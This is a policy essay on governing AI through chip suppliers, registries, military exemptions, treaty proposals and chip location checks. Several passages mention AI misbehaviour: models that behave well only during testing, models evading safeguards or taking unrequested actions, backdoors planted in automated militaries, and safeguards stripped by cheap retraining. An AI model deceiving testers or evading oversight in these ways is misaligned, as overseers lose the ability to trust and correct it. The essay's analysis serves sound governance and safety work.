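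A developer that bought its own chips would order about 3,600 eight-chip servers. The chips alone would cost nearly $1 billion at the H100's launch price of $34,000 each. Nvidia or the server maker would see the order, and a sales registry would record it. Checks on cloud customers would not detect the purchase, because the developer would not be renting any chips.

**Chips from its parent company.** Google could do the run on its own processors in its own buildings. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of these processors in the third quarter of 2026, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. The run would need about 1.5% of that computing power. Broadcom and TSMC would know the chips existed, but only Google would know how it was using them.

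If a developer split a training run across thirty cloud providers, each would supply fewer than 1,000 chips and receive about $13 million. None would reach the limit of roughly 1,000 chips that Trager and colleagues suggest for data centres that rent to unlicensed firms, so a regulator would find the run only by combining the providers' records.

If a defence ministry bought 29,000 chips, the seller would have the same record of the sale as it would for a company. A sales registry could therefore reveal a state programme that developer rules miss, unless lawmakers exempted government purchases. They might well do so, since Sastry and colleagues warn that disclosing information about military data centres may be particularly sensitive.

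### Cheaper training

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less computing power. If the amount needed fell to a third each year, for example, the hidden run would take about 9,700 H100s after one year, 3,200 after two and 1,100 after three. Soon afterwards, a rule that started at 1,000 chips would no longer cover it. Faster chips would make this happen even sooner.

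Sastry and colleagues reply that the largest developers benefit from the same discoveries and still buy more chips, so the most capable models at any given time remain visible. In 2024, Belfield thought a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP was possible by 2030. Such a run would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's training did and would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

This reply works for dangers that appear only in the most capable models, but not for dangers that remain the same as models improve. A model that can help someone make a pathogen can still do so after better models overtake it, and the cost of training another like it keeps falling. Supplier rules might give a government a few years' warning before small groups could train such a model. Sastry and colleagues suggest using that time, and the large clusters that governments can still monitor, to develop defences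 against biological and cyber attacks.

### Training across many sites

Chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, so developers have usually put them in one place. Better methods could let developers split a run among many smaller data centres, and Belfield accepts that this would weaken the case for supplier rules. The cluster rule in the 2023 order was especially vulnerable to such splitting because it counted only the chips in a single data centre.

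Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and slower connections between the sites would probably increase that number. A sales registry would still count all the chips, but as thousands of ordinary purchases by cloud providers, with nothing to connect them to one customer. The run would also be hard to pick out by its size, because companies outside the big five owned about 29% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, roughly 200 times what the run requires.

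American tax law deals with a similar problem. A business must report cash payments above $10,000, even if the customer splits the money into several related payments. But a customer can still avoid a report by buying ten cheap cars from ten dealers. To catch developers who split their training across cloud providers in the same way, the providers would have to send their records to one office that could match customers across companies and identify the owners of shell companies. Even then, a developer could rent some of its chips in a country that did not take part. Distributed training is therefore a serious problem for a purely national system, but a smaller one if the main chip-owning countries cooperate.

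### Computing power used after training

Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that training thresholds do not count the computing power used to run models, and developers now use much of their computing power this way. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power to run its products and the rest for research, including training.

The shift from training models to running them weakens training thresholds more than supplier rules, because running models takes chips too. A company that serves a billion users needs an enormous number of chips, and its suppliers know about them. But registries might have to record more than raw speed, because how well a chip runs AI agents also depends on its memory and its links to other chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold.

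A few copies of a dangerous model are much harder to find. Someone who stole one and ran it on 50 rented chips would look like thousands of other customers. In that case, the developer's security would probably matter more than any duty on suppliers.

### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Critics also object that the amount of computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train. A run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 29 H100s for 100 days. Biden's order set a lower reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but it relied on developers to disclose what data they used. A cloud provider that had to investigate every customer using 29 chips would spend nearly all its time investigating harmless work.

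Small changes to finished models are even harder to detect. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of commercial and downloadable models by retraining them on as few as ten examples. On OpenAI's service this cost less than $0.20, too little for any supplier to notice. Gomes also argues that restricting access can push people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and models on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. He would still regulate hardware, keeping models open but building checks into the chips that run them. His objection to restricting access applies mainly to refusing service, since a customer has much less reason to leave a provider that only records its name.

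Belfield defends computing power as a first filter because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start training a model, whereas people often learn what the model can do only after it has been trained or even released. A regulator can use that estimate to decide which projects to examine, and then test the models. The Future of Life Institute would add other triggers, such as the amount of training data or a model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, and meeting any one of them would lead to an audit. Suppliers can't provide most of this information. Nvidia knows how many chips it sold, and Microsoft knows how long a customer used them, but the regulator has to get test scores from the developer.

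## The case for regulating governments' military and research AI

A chip registry might show that a defence ministry had bought enough chips to train a frontier model, but it would not entitle anyone outside the ministry to ask whether the model had passed a safety test or who could give it orders. People who want safety law to cover governments think someone outside the ministry should have that right. They have several separate reasons, and the strength of each depends partly on how much AI governments run.

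### How much AI computing governments own

Governments and universities owned about 60% of the total performance of large AI clusters in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies owned about 80% in 2025. The remainder had owners from both sectors, or belonged to private projects that drew more than a quarter of their funding from a government. Epoch AI estimates that public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while private ones grew by a factor of 2.7. If both rates held for another year, the public share would have fallen to about 11% in 2026.

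These figures are only a rough guide to what governments control. They count universities as public owners, so governments own less than the public share. The figures could also understate government control, because a ministry can rent chips from Amazon and an intelligence service has good reason to keep its own clusters out of public datasets. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a newer set of estimates, has no category for governments. Its China category counts chips sold to companies based there, not chips that the Chinese state owns.

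Even 1% of the AI computing power in use at the end of 2025 would be enough for five simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, each lasting about 100 days. A rich government that wanted to train a frontier model might find engineers harder to get than chips.

There is no public evidence that any government has trained a frontier model itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that governments are investing in their own models, data and infrastructure, although advanced model development remains concentrated in a few countries. A secret programme could exist, but the Pentagon's purchases from companies are some evidence against an American one, since it would have less need to buy if it had its own frontier model.

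### The Genesis Mission

The largest risks from public research may come from programmes that combine AI with laboratory science. President Trump launched one such programme, the Genesis Mission, in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). The founding order, the White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the department to combine national-laboratory supercomputers and cloud computing on one platform, where scientists can train large models for particular sciences and AI agents can automate parts of their research. The department must also review which laboratories have robots that could run experiments directed by AI.

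The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. In *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission*, Horwath (2026) describes a $5 billion programme in which Los Alamos and Sandia, both nuclear weapons laboratories, lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy and critical minerals. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons programme, also plans two Nvidia-powered supercomputers for Los Alamos, called Mission and Vision (NNSA, 2026).

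Most of this work is very different from frontier development. A model that predicts how plasma moves in a fusion reactor can't help a criminal hack a bank. But the order also lists biotechnology among its priorities, and its safeguards are mainly about security. The department must protect the platform from intruders, vet outside users and send the President an annual report on its progress and partnerships. The order does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, though other federal rules may apply to particular experiments.

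### Commercial models in surveillance and targeting

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The networks handle information that is secret or more sensitive. The department wants the models to combine data, help staff follow events and support decisions in the field.

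*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) warned about commercial AI models being adapted for military use. It argues that policymakers worry so much about AI helping to build biological or nuclear weapons that they neglect its existing military uses in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. A company trains a general-purpose model on huge amounts of data, including personal information collected from the web or bought from brokers. A military or its contractor then retrains the model on military data. The personal details that advertisers use to find customers can then help an army find targets. One contractor, Primer, was already advertising software that wrote targeting reports from public sources, which are full of errors and deliberate misinformation.

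Khlaaf and colleagues point to Lavender and two other Israeli systems, which used personal data to help choose targets in Gaza and contributed to a large civilian death toll. These systems are evidence of what can happen when an army relies on error-prone predictions about people. They are weaker evidence of how a commercial chatbot would perform in the same job, because none was a general-purpose model.

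Khlaaf and colleagues also argue that commercial models are insecure. An attacker can plant false examples on websites that a developer later uses as training data, and the military can't trace everyone who labelled or corrected that data. They add that President Biden's reporting rule did little about military use, because almost no model had then reached its threshold. Training runs have grown since, but a small model built for one targeting task could still fall well below the threshold.

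The Pentagon has since moved much further towards commercial AI. In 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier companies, and GenAI.mil and the eight agreements followed. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) raised concerns about misuse of the tools and about how little Congress and the public know of their use. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the Pentagon's AI office later changed its name on President Trump's orders and that experts urged it to publish more, as its predecessor had done.

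A Senate bill by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would have the Pentagon use its buying power to get more information from AI developers (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the department who can access their models' files, and whether a model has evaded safeguards or taken actions nobody asked for. They would also have to report thefts and other national security incidents within 72 hours and confirm every 90 days that their information was still accurate. Because these duties fall on contractors, the bill would not require anyone to report on a model the Pentagon built itself.

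This gap would matter more if governments took up a suggestion by Khlaaf and colleagues to assess whether armed forces can build their own models without commercial sources. Separate models might be harder to poison, although Khlaaf and colleagues accept that these models would still make mistakes and leak data. But a military that stopped buying commercial models would lose the indirect protection of civilian safety law.

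### Whether a new owner changes the danger

The simplest reason to regulate state AI is that a model's abilities do not depend on who owns it. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes three emergencies the American government should prepare for. All three involve companies, so one can check how much of the danger would remain if a public laboratory had built the model instead.

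In the first scenario, a company uses its newest model to automate AI research. Progress speeds up tenfold, and the model becomes good at hacking and deception. Testers can't tell whether it is helpful or only appears to be. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. A defence laboratory could go through all of these steps, with a rival state in place of the competitor. The second scenario, in which foreign spies steal a model, would also unfold in much the same way there.

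The third scenario does depend on who owns the model. In it, users get around the safeguards on a publicly released model and use it to develop a biological weapon. A laboratory that never lets outsiders use its model avoids most of this danger, unless someone steals the model or an employee misuses it.

Wasil and colleagues claim only that these scenarios are plausible, and some researchers reject the assumptions behind them. Armed forces also face more ordinary failures. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) describe a targeting model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert, though its commander may still trust it. They note that no binding standards govern how countries design, test or deploy such systems.

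The controls at public laboratories help against spies and reckless managers, but they do much less against a model that behaves well only during testing. A defender of the exemptions could cite the laboratories' security clearances, guarded buildings and chain of command, and the absence of shareholders pressing for an early release. However, a security clearance does not make an engineer any better at detecting that a model behaves differently when it is tested.

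Secrecy is a better reason to treat the state differently. Publishing a defence ministry's test results might show an enemy where its systems fail. That is a reason to send the results only to a small group of cleared reviewers, but not a reason to skip the tests. Wasil and colleagues want the government to place resident inspectors inside AI companies, as it does at nuclear plants. An inspector with the right clearance could also work in a weapons laboratory.

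### Moving work out of the law's reach

An exemption for government programmes may also give private developers a way around the law. Suppose a law requires a company to stop training a model that has failed a safety test. The company could offer to continue the project in a national laboratory or under a defence contract, where the law does not apply. It would keep its staff and much of what they learned. The Genesis order already directs officials to draw up standard agreements for research partnerships and for sharing models with companies. These agreements have good uses, but they would also make such a move easier.

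It is also getting harder to tell which AI projects belong to the state. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End* argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, subsidies and dependence on government contracts, and that this has already begun in AI. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5% stake. A law that exempted "government projects" without defining them might exempt a company the government partly owned.

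A developer would give up a great deal by leaving the civilian market, which weakens this argument. Under the EU's military exemption, a company that also wanted to sell its model to banks would still have to comply. None of the works cited here names a developer that has moved a project to escape a safety rule. Developers have more reason to use the exemption temporarily. A company might train a model and use it internally under a defence contract for a year, then do the required tests only before releasing a civilian version. By then, the model would already have posed some of the risks of internal use without being tested for them.

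Lawmakers could deal with the threat of evasion without regulating every military system, by applying the ordinary rules to any project whose developer keeps the right to sell the model, or a close copy, to civilian customers. The threat is therefore a good reason to draft exemptions narrowly, but a weak reason to regulate a model that a ministry builds and never shares.

### AI and the power to coerce

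Governments have police, soldiers and spies, so an AI system that always obeys the leader could do more damage in a government than in most other organisations. A coup normally needs many officers and soldiers to pass on orders and carry them out, and any of them may refuse. In 2025 several writers, including Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar in their influential work on how a small group could seize power, argued that AI could remove this obstacle.

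One mechanism is replacing soldiers and police with AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't antagonise its own security forces too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Their members can also refuse particular orders. Autonomous weapons and automated policing weaken both checks. Better surveillance could also let a government break up a protest movement before it grows large enough to matter.

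Another risk, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), is that someone could secretly take control of an automated military through a backdoor, instructions planted by an insider, or hacking. The plotters might be foreign enemies, employees of the company that built the system, or leaders already in office who want to escape the limits on their power. A general who wanted to subvert a human army would have to persuade thousands of people, but an engineer might need to alter only one model that runs on thousands of drones.

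People plotting to seize power could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a model that nobody else can use. Without oversight, they could begin using it to gain power. A head of government with the same access would also have an army from the start.

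*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) connects these worries with older research on coups. Rulers have often divided their armed forces so that no one commander could seize power. The paper argues that dividing control over AI helps only if no single group can block every way of regaining control. Suppose a government could regain control of its drones by cancelling a commander's access, installing a clean copy of the software, or shutting down the data centre. Plotters would have to win over only one contractor if it handled all three methods, but three separate bodies if each handled one independently.

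A leader willing to overthrow the constitution will probably ignore a safety law too, but the law can still help earlier, while the plot depends on people who are not part of it. If outside auditors examine every military model for hidden instructions, an engineer ordered to add some has to deceive the auditors, and has a clear legal reason to refuse. However, the leader could dismiss the auditors before giving the order.

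Regulating only governments would be a mistake, as the executive in *AI Behind Closed Doors* shows, because it would leave one group of possible plotters unregulated and might even strengthen them. The usual tests for frontier models would not help much, because a model that is useless for making weapons can still be very good at tracking opposition politicians. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* notes that elected leaders now erode democracy more often by gradually expanding their powers than by classic coups. This argument supports rules on who can command a system, who can change it, and whom the state may use it to watch.

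### What a rival would accept

The last argument concerns agreements between countries. Suppose the United States and China both limited how much computing power their companies could use for training, but exempted their armed forces. Chinese officials might see OpenAI stop a large run but not know whether the Pentagon had rented the idle chips the next day. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the gap between civilian and military AI is unusually small, so each side would learn little about the other's strength from a limit on companies alone. They also warn that governments may overestimate what military AI can do and overspend for fear of falling behind.

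Neither side has much public information about the other's military AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' list of military AI systems publicly documented between 2019 and 2024 includes three from China: the People's Liberation Army's ChatBIT command system, a drone carrier called Jetank, and a patrol ship. According to the list, China had demonstrated all three but deployed none. The list probably reflects what China publishes more than what it has. The Pentagon is more open about its suppliers, and Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) could discuss the eight agreements within weeks. But a list of suppliers doesn't show how large a model the Pentagon may be training.

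The fear behind the "unilateral disarmament" reply can also support the case for regulating military AI. If the Pentagon will not slow down unless China's military does, any agreement that slows them has to cover both.

History gives little reason to expect major powers to agree to limit their military AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The multilateral approach with a strong record is non-proliferation combined with norms on use, as with nuclear weapons. That record also casts some doubt on the premise that governments won't accept limits that spare another country's military, since most countries joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty even though it let five states keep their nuclear weapons.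 But the treaty mainly restrained countries without nuclear weapons. It did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building thousands more, and in AI the United States and China are closer to the position those two countries were in.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider restrictions backed by verification and an international monopoly on advanced AI. Verified restrictions might face problems that no technology can solve, while a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring but could take some sovereignty from countries. They think it is too early to say which approach is most feasible. Distrust between rivals explains what an agreement would have to include, but it doesn't show that one is achievable or give a government a reason to regulate its own military in the meantime. The risks of losing control of a model, or of a leader misusing it, do give a government that reason,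 because they would exist even if it had no rival.

### When research should lose its exemption

Lawmakers exempt research for reasons largely unrelated to national security. Most research models are small, and a university team of four can't hire an outside auditor. Safety researchers sometimes need to build a model that lies or cheats to learn how to detect such behaviour, and a rule against dangerous models could stop them. Openness also lets other scientists find mistakes. Simmons-Edler and colleagues fear that military interest in AI will lead governments to ban publications, restrict researchers' travel and put university laboratories under classification rules. Heavy safety regulation of public research could have some of the same effects.

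A model that scientists build with good intentions could still be used for harm if someone steals it. An exemption for models whose sole purpose is research, like the EU's, could cover a system that designs viruses as long as only scientists used it. The Institute for Law & AI sees the Genesis Mission as an opportunity to modernise federal oversight of research that could be misused, because AI, large datasets and automated laboratories are speeding up science. It singles out biotechnology as a field where the risk of misuse arises routinely.

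The case for scrutiny is strongest when a government's model would trigger duties if a company had built it. If a national laboratory trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, it should run the same tests for dangerous abilities as OpenAI would. Before testing the model, the laboratory would know no more than a company would about what it could do, although the laboratory might have a good reason to keep the results secret.

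Biological models can be dangerous at a much smaller size, so officials would have to look at the training data and at what the models control. A small model that predicts which materials will make a better battery could keep its exemption. A small model trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses should face a review before anyone connects it to a robotic laboratory, because the robots could turn a bad suggestion into a real organism with fewer people there to notice.

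A model's status can also change after training. If a university posts the model's files online, anyone can download them and the university can't take them back, so a review should come before publication. If a weapons laboratory builds a model to study explosions and military planners start using it to choose targets, it is no longer only a research model, even though it still runs on the same computer. A short declaration of the model's purpose, training data and users, which the laboratory would have to update when any of these changed, would reveal many such cases and create little work for the team of four.

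## Proposals for one agreement covering companies, chips and states

Limiting one group of AI developers can shift the work to another. If the United States capped its companies' training runs, a Chinese company could take the lead, an American company could move abroad, or the Pentagon could take over the work. Some writers therefore want a single set of rules covering companies, chips and governments.

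Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make the strictest version of this argument in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, and have drafted a treaty to stop anyone from building *superintelligence*, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

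Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that developers can usually get round a local ban by moving, and that governments must agree "to stop themselves" as well as their companies. Belfield worries about a "compute haven", a country whose weak rules attract developers as a tax haven attracts money.

The six-month estimate may be too low if an American slowdown also slowed China, as Lifland and colleagues expect. But even a longer delay would be far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues think the world may need.

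Gaps in coverage matter more for some dangers than for others. A law that made nine out of ten developers guard against biological misuse would still prevent some attacks. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the tenth developer could still cause that disaster by building one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, although India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built weapons. Scher and colleagues would count a similar record for superintelligence as a failure. Anyone who doubts their premise has much less reason to accept the burdens of full coverage.

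### What each design would limit

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Member governments and everyone under them; non-members may not own large clusters | Frontier developers, and countries that import advanced chips; probably not China | Anyone using AI chips, under an agreement that includes at least the United States and China |
| What counts | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP banned, 10²² to 10²⁴ monitored; clusters above 16 H100-equivalents kept in monitored sites | Training above about 10²⁶ FLOP; large shipments of the best chips | For example, training capped at 10²⁷ FLOP and running a model at 10²⁰ FLOP a second |
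| Who checks | A joint technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors | National regulators and an international agency | Governments, working through chip makers |
| What violators face | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes | Loss of access to new chips | Chips that stop working, and legal liability |

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the compute at which most American legislation begins to apply. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much, and 50 to 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, give officials supervised access to its data and use only approved techniques. The run could start only after American and Chinese inspectors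 at the site had agreed in writing.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep them in a declared, monitored facility, though they could still own the chips and use them remotely. Factories that could not track their new AI chips would have to stop making them.

Belfield would let frontier development continue under supervision. Developers would first notify their government of large training runs, and might later need its permission. An International AI Agency, modelled on the UN-linked agency that inspects nuclear sites, would set common standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share the benefits of AI. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar its members from exporting large numbers of advanced chips to countries that did not meet those standards. The United States, its allies and leading companies would also train frontier models together, in a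 partnership resembling the F-35 fighter programme. If a pilot went well, the partnership could get priority access to the newest chips, and private projects would gradually join it.

Aguirre's example cap on training is a thousand times higher than the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would ban it. He would also require developers to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. His second cap, on how fast a model may run, equals the peak speed of about 100,000 H100s and is meant to stop AI from running too quickly for people to control. Aguirre accepts that caps this high could still allow AI powerful enough to cause severe disruption. For systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, he would add strict liability, and in some cases personal criminal liability for company leaders.

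### Military and state projects

Scher and colleagues' draft has no military exemption. Under Article IV, each government promises not to conduct banned training runs or permit anyone in its jurisdiction to conduct them. A banned run by the Pentagon would break the treaty, as would one by OpenAI. The technical body could approve exceptions for activities it considered safe, such as medical technology, but the United States or China could veto them.

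Article VII allows lighter checks at sensitive sites, with more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors. An intelligence agency, for example, might have more than 16 H100-equivalents for secret work unrelated to AI. Scher and colleagues would still require proof that the agency was not training a banned model. They concede that other countries might think the lighter checks unfair.

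The draft treaty is weaker when a government hides a project. Members could request an inspection at 24 hours' notice, but the treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it unanimously. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would keep using its intelligence agencies to watch the other. The treaty would also protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum.

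Belfield proposes no separate rule for military models. He relies partly on the joint project, because a government would find it harder to hide a large training run from partners who shared the chips and the cost. The international agency, Congress and the courts could also oversee the project. But the US government would probably make the main decisions and only consult its allies, and a member could still train a smaller military model by itself.

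A limit built into a chip applies to armed forces as well as companies. Aguirre would use chips that need regular permission to keep working. By default, the company that sold the chip would give that permission, and China's army is unlikely to depend on chips that an American company could turn off. Aguirre suggests that several parties could share the power to approve the chips' use, but each government would then have to accept that foreigners might help to switch off its military computers.

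### Punishing violators

The main penalty Belfield proposes is withholding new chips. He expects this to work because chips become outdated within a few years, so a country could not stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. The threat would work best on countries that import their chips, such as the United Arab Emirates. It would have little effect on China, which Belfield expects to remain outside the agreement and under separate export controls.

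Aguirre's chips would enforce the limits automatically, but *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that if each chip has its own cap, a developer could get round the limits by splitting a large training run into many smaller ones. Aguirre would also restrict which chips can connect to one another, which should make this harder.

Scher and colleagues propose starting with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, or in an emergency, a member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. Members could do this even to countries that had never joined. A country that left the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters, and could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

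The veto that could block an inspection could probably also stop the Council from finding the United States or China in violation. The treaty would let another member attack before the Council reviewed the case, with the review coming afterwards. In practice, each of the two powers would rely on its own willingness to attack the other. Scher and colleagues think an explicit threat would deter cheating, but a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

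### What sixteen chips can do

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit to let hobbyists keep their computers while preventing anyone from completing a banned training run in a practical length of time. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, each does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so together they do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵.

- To 10²² FLOP, where monitoring starts: 1.6 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 18 days
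- To 10²³ FLOP, the limit for retraining older models: about six months
- To 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models: about five years

Scher and colleagues' own figures are seven days for the first limit and two years for the last. They assume the chips run at 50% efficiency and use a less precise number format that doubles their speed.

The 16-chip limit therefore gives little protection at the lowest threshold, since an unmonitored cluster could pass that threshold in a few weeks. It protects the ban on training new models much better, because few people would wait five years for a model that was already behind the frontier when they started. Retraining is the weak point, because someone could download an existing model and retrain it beyond the legal limit within six months, without owning enough chips to attract an inspection.

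A group with more money could also hide several small clusters. Ten would cost about $5 million and could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months, if slow connections between them did not delay the work. The draft forbids combining chips in this way, but enforcing the ban would require finding them. A cluster of sixteen H100s uses only about 11 kilowatts. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They studied eight proposals, including Scher and colleagues' and Aguirre's, and expect that as the limits get lower, the search for hidden chips will fail before other controls do. Epoch AI could match only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counted to the companies that owned them.

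Scher and colleagues admit that finding clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult. Their treaty would give governments 120 days to find every cluster above the limit, but in their timetable they do not expect governments to register the 16-chip clusters until the second year.

### Why the limits extend to research

More efficient training would weaken the 16-chip limit too. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate at which the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, two years into the treaty, sixteen chips could match a model trained today with 10²⁴ FLOP in under seven months. A year later, they could do it in about ten weeks. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

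Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on faster AI chips. The ban would also cover teaching and publishing the forbidden methods. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make this oversight plausible. But a small team working on a different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, and officials could easily miss it.

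Limits on computing power might help slow the discovery of better algorithms by making experiments harder. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that caps could have this effect, but at levels 10 to 100 times lower than the computing power used to train frontier models in 2025. Aguirre's example cap of 10²⁷ FLOP is probably much too high. He accepts that better algorithms might force governments to lower the cap or make it largely irrelevant.

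### Costs and political support

Scher and colleagues' plan would give up the most benefits. Its halt could last for decades, cost companies and investors a lot of money, and end the American lead in AI. People could still use existing models, and researchers could still build specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. But patients might die waiting for treatments that a stronger general-purpose model would have helped to find. Aguirre's higher caps would keep more of these benefits, and Belfield's plan would keep most of them but accept more of the risk from frontier models.

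Any control over chips gives a government power, and these plans would add to it. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, officials could use the monitoring of researchers to punish dissent. Aguirre concedes that his plan resembles nationalising computation, but he thinks this is safer than having governments take over the most powerful AI itself. Belfield accepts that the partnership he proposes might cut the number of frontier projects from about four to one. He also accepts that countries denied chips might resent the hierarchy, as some resent the privileges of the five recognised nuclear powers.

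Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to someone who expects AI to remain a tool that governments can misuse, because the treaty would give the US and Chinese governments the final say over everyone else's large training runs. Limiting the officials' authority and requiring public reporting could reduce the danger of misuse, but citizens of an authoritarian country would have little power to enforce either measure.

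None of the plans has enough political support. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The biggest AI labs have since endorsed a slower pace, a much smaller commitment than a halt. Aguirre thinks changing governments' minds will probably take either a major public campaign or a serious AI accident. Belfield expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build, and ranks the allied partnership as less feasible than a private or purely national project.

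Scher and colleagues suggest starting with less demanding steps. The United States and China could promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, then tell each other about large training runs, and only later agree on limits. But a gradual approach gives companies time to build stronger models and buy more chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models could do little to advance AI research, so their draft concentrates on training and lets people keep running those models. A treaty signed after several more generations of AI would probably also need to control how people use models, which would require much closer surveillance.

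## Whether chips can be located and their use checked

A law that made suppliers track their products, or a treaty that limited training runs, would need a way to tell where chips are and what they are computing. Supporters of supplier duties think the chips themselves can provide much of this information. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's main trade body, is doubtful. Its president, John Neuffer, opposed blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms on chips in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). He was objecting to a bill that would require a way to check whether exported AI chips had ended up in countries such as China.

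Part of the disagreement comes from treating locating a chip and checking its use as the same problem. Engineers already have a fairly good way to find out which country a chip is in, but their methods for showing a regulator how it has been used are much weaker.

### Timing a chip's reply

*Location verification* by signal timing relies on the fact that nothing travels faster than light. It needs a *landmark*, a trusted server whose position the regulator knows. A check works as follows:

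1. The chip maker stores a secret key inside each chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot create them.
2. The landmark sends the chip a random number.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The landmark checks the signature and records how long the reply took.

The number is different each time, so nobody can prepare the reply in advance. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to go out and back, so the chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond the reply took.

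Suppose an exporter has sold a server to a data centre in Singapore, and officials suspect that someone has moved it to Hong Kong, about 2,600 km away. A landmark in Singapore sends the challenge to a chip in the server. If the chip is in Hong Kong, the signal must travel at least 5,200 km there and back, which takes more than 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A valid reply after 4 milliseconds would put the chip within 600 km of the landmark and rule out Hong Kong.

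A slow reply is harder to interpret. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely follow the shortest route, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. A chip in the right building might take 20 milliseconds to answer over a congested connection. Officials can remove much of this delay by repeating the test and using the fastest reply, since congestion can only slow a signal down. If every reply is slow, they can't confirm that the chip is in Singapore, but they haven't shown that it is elsewhere.

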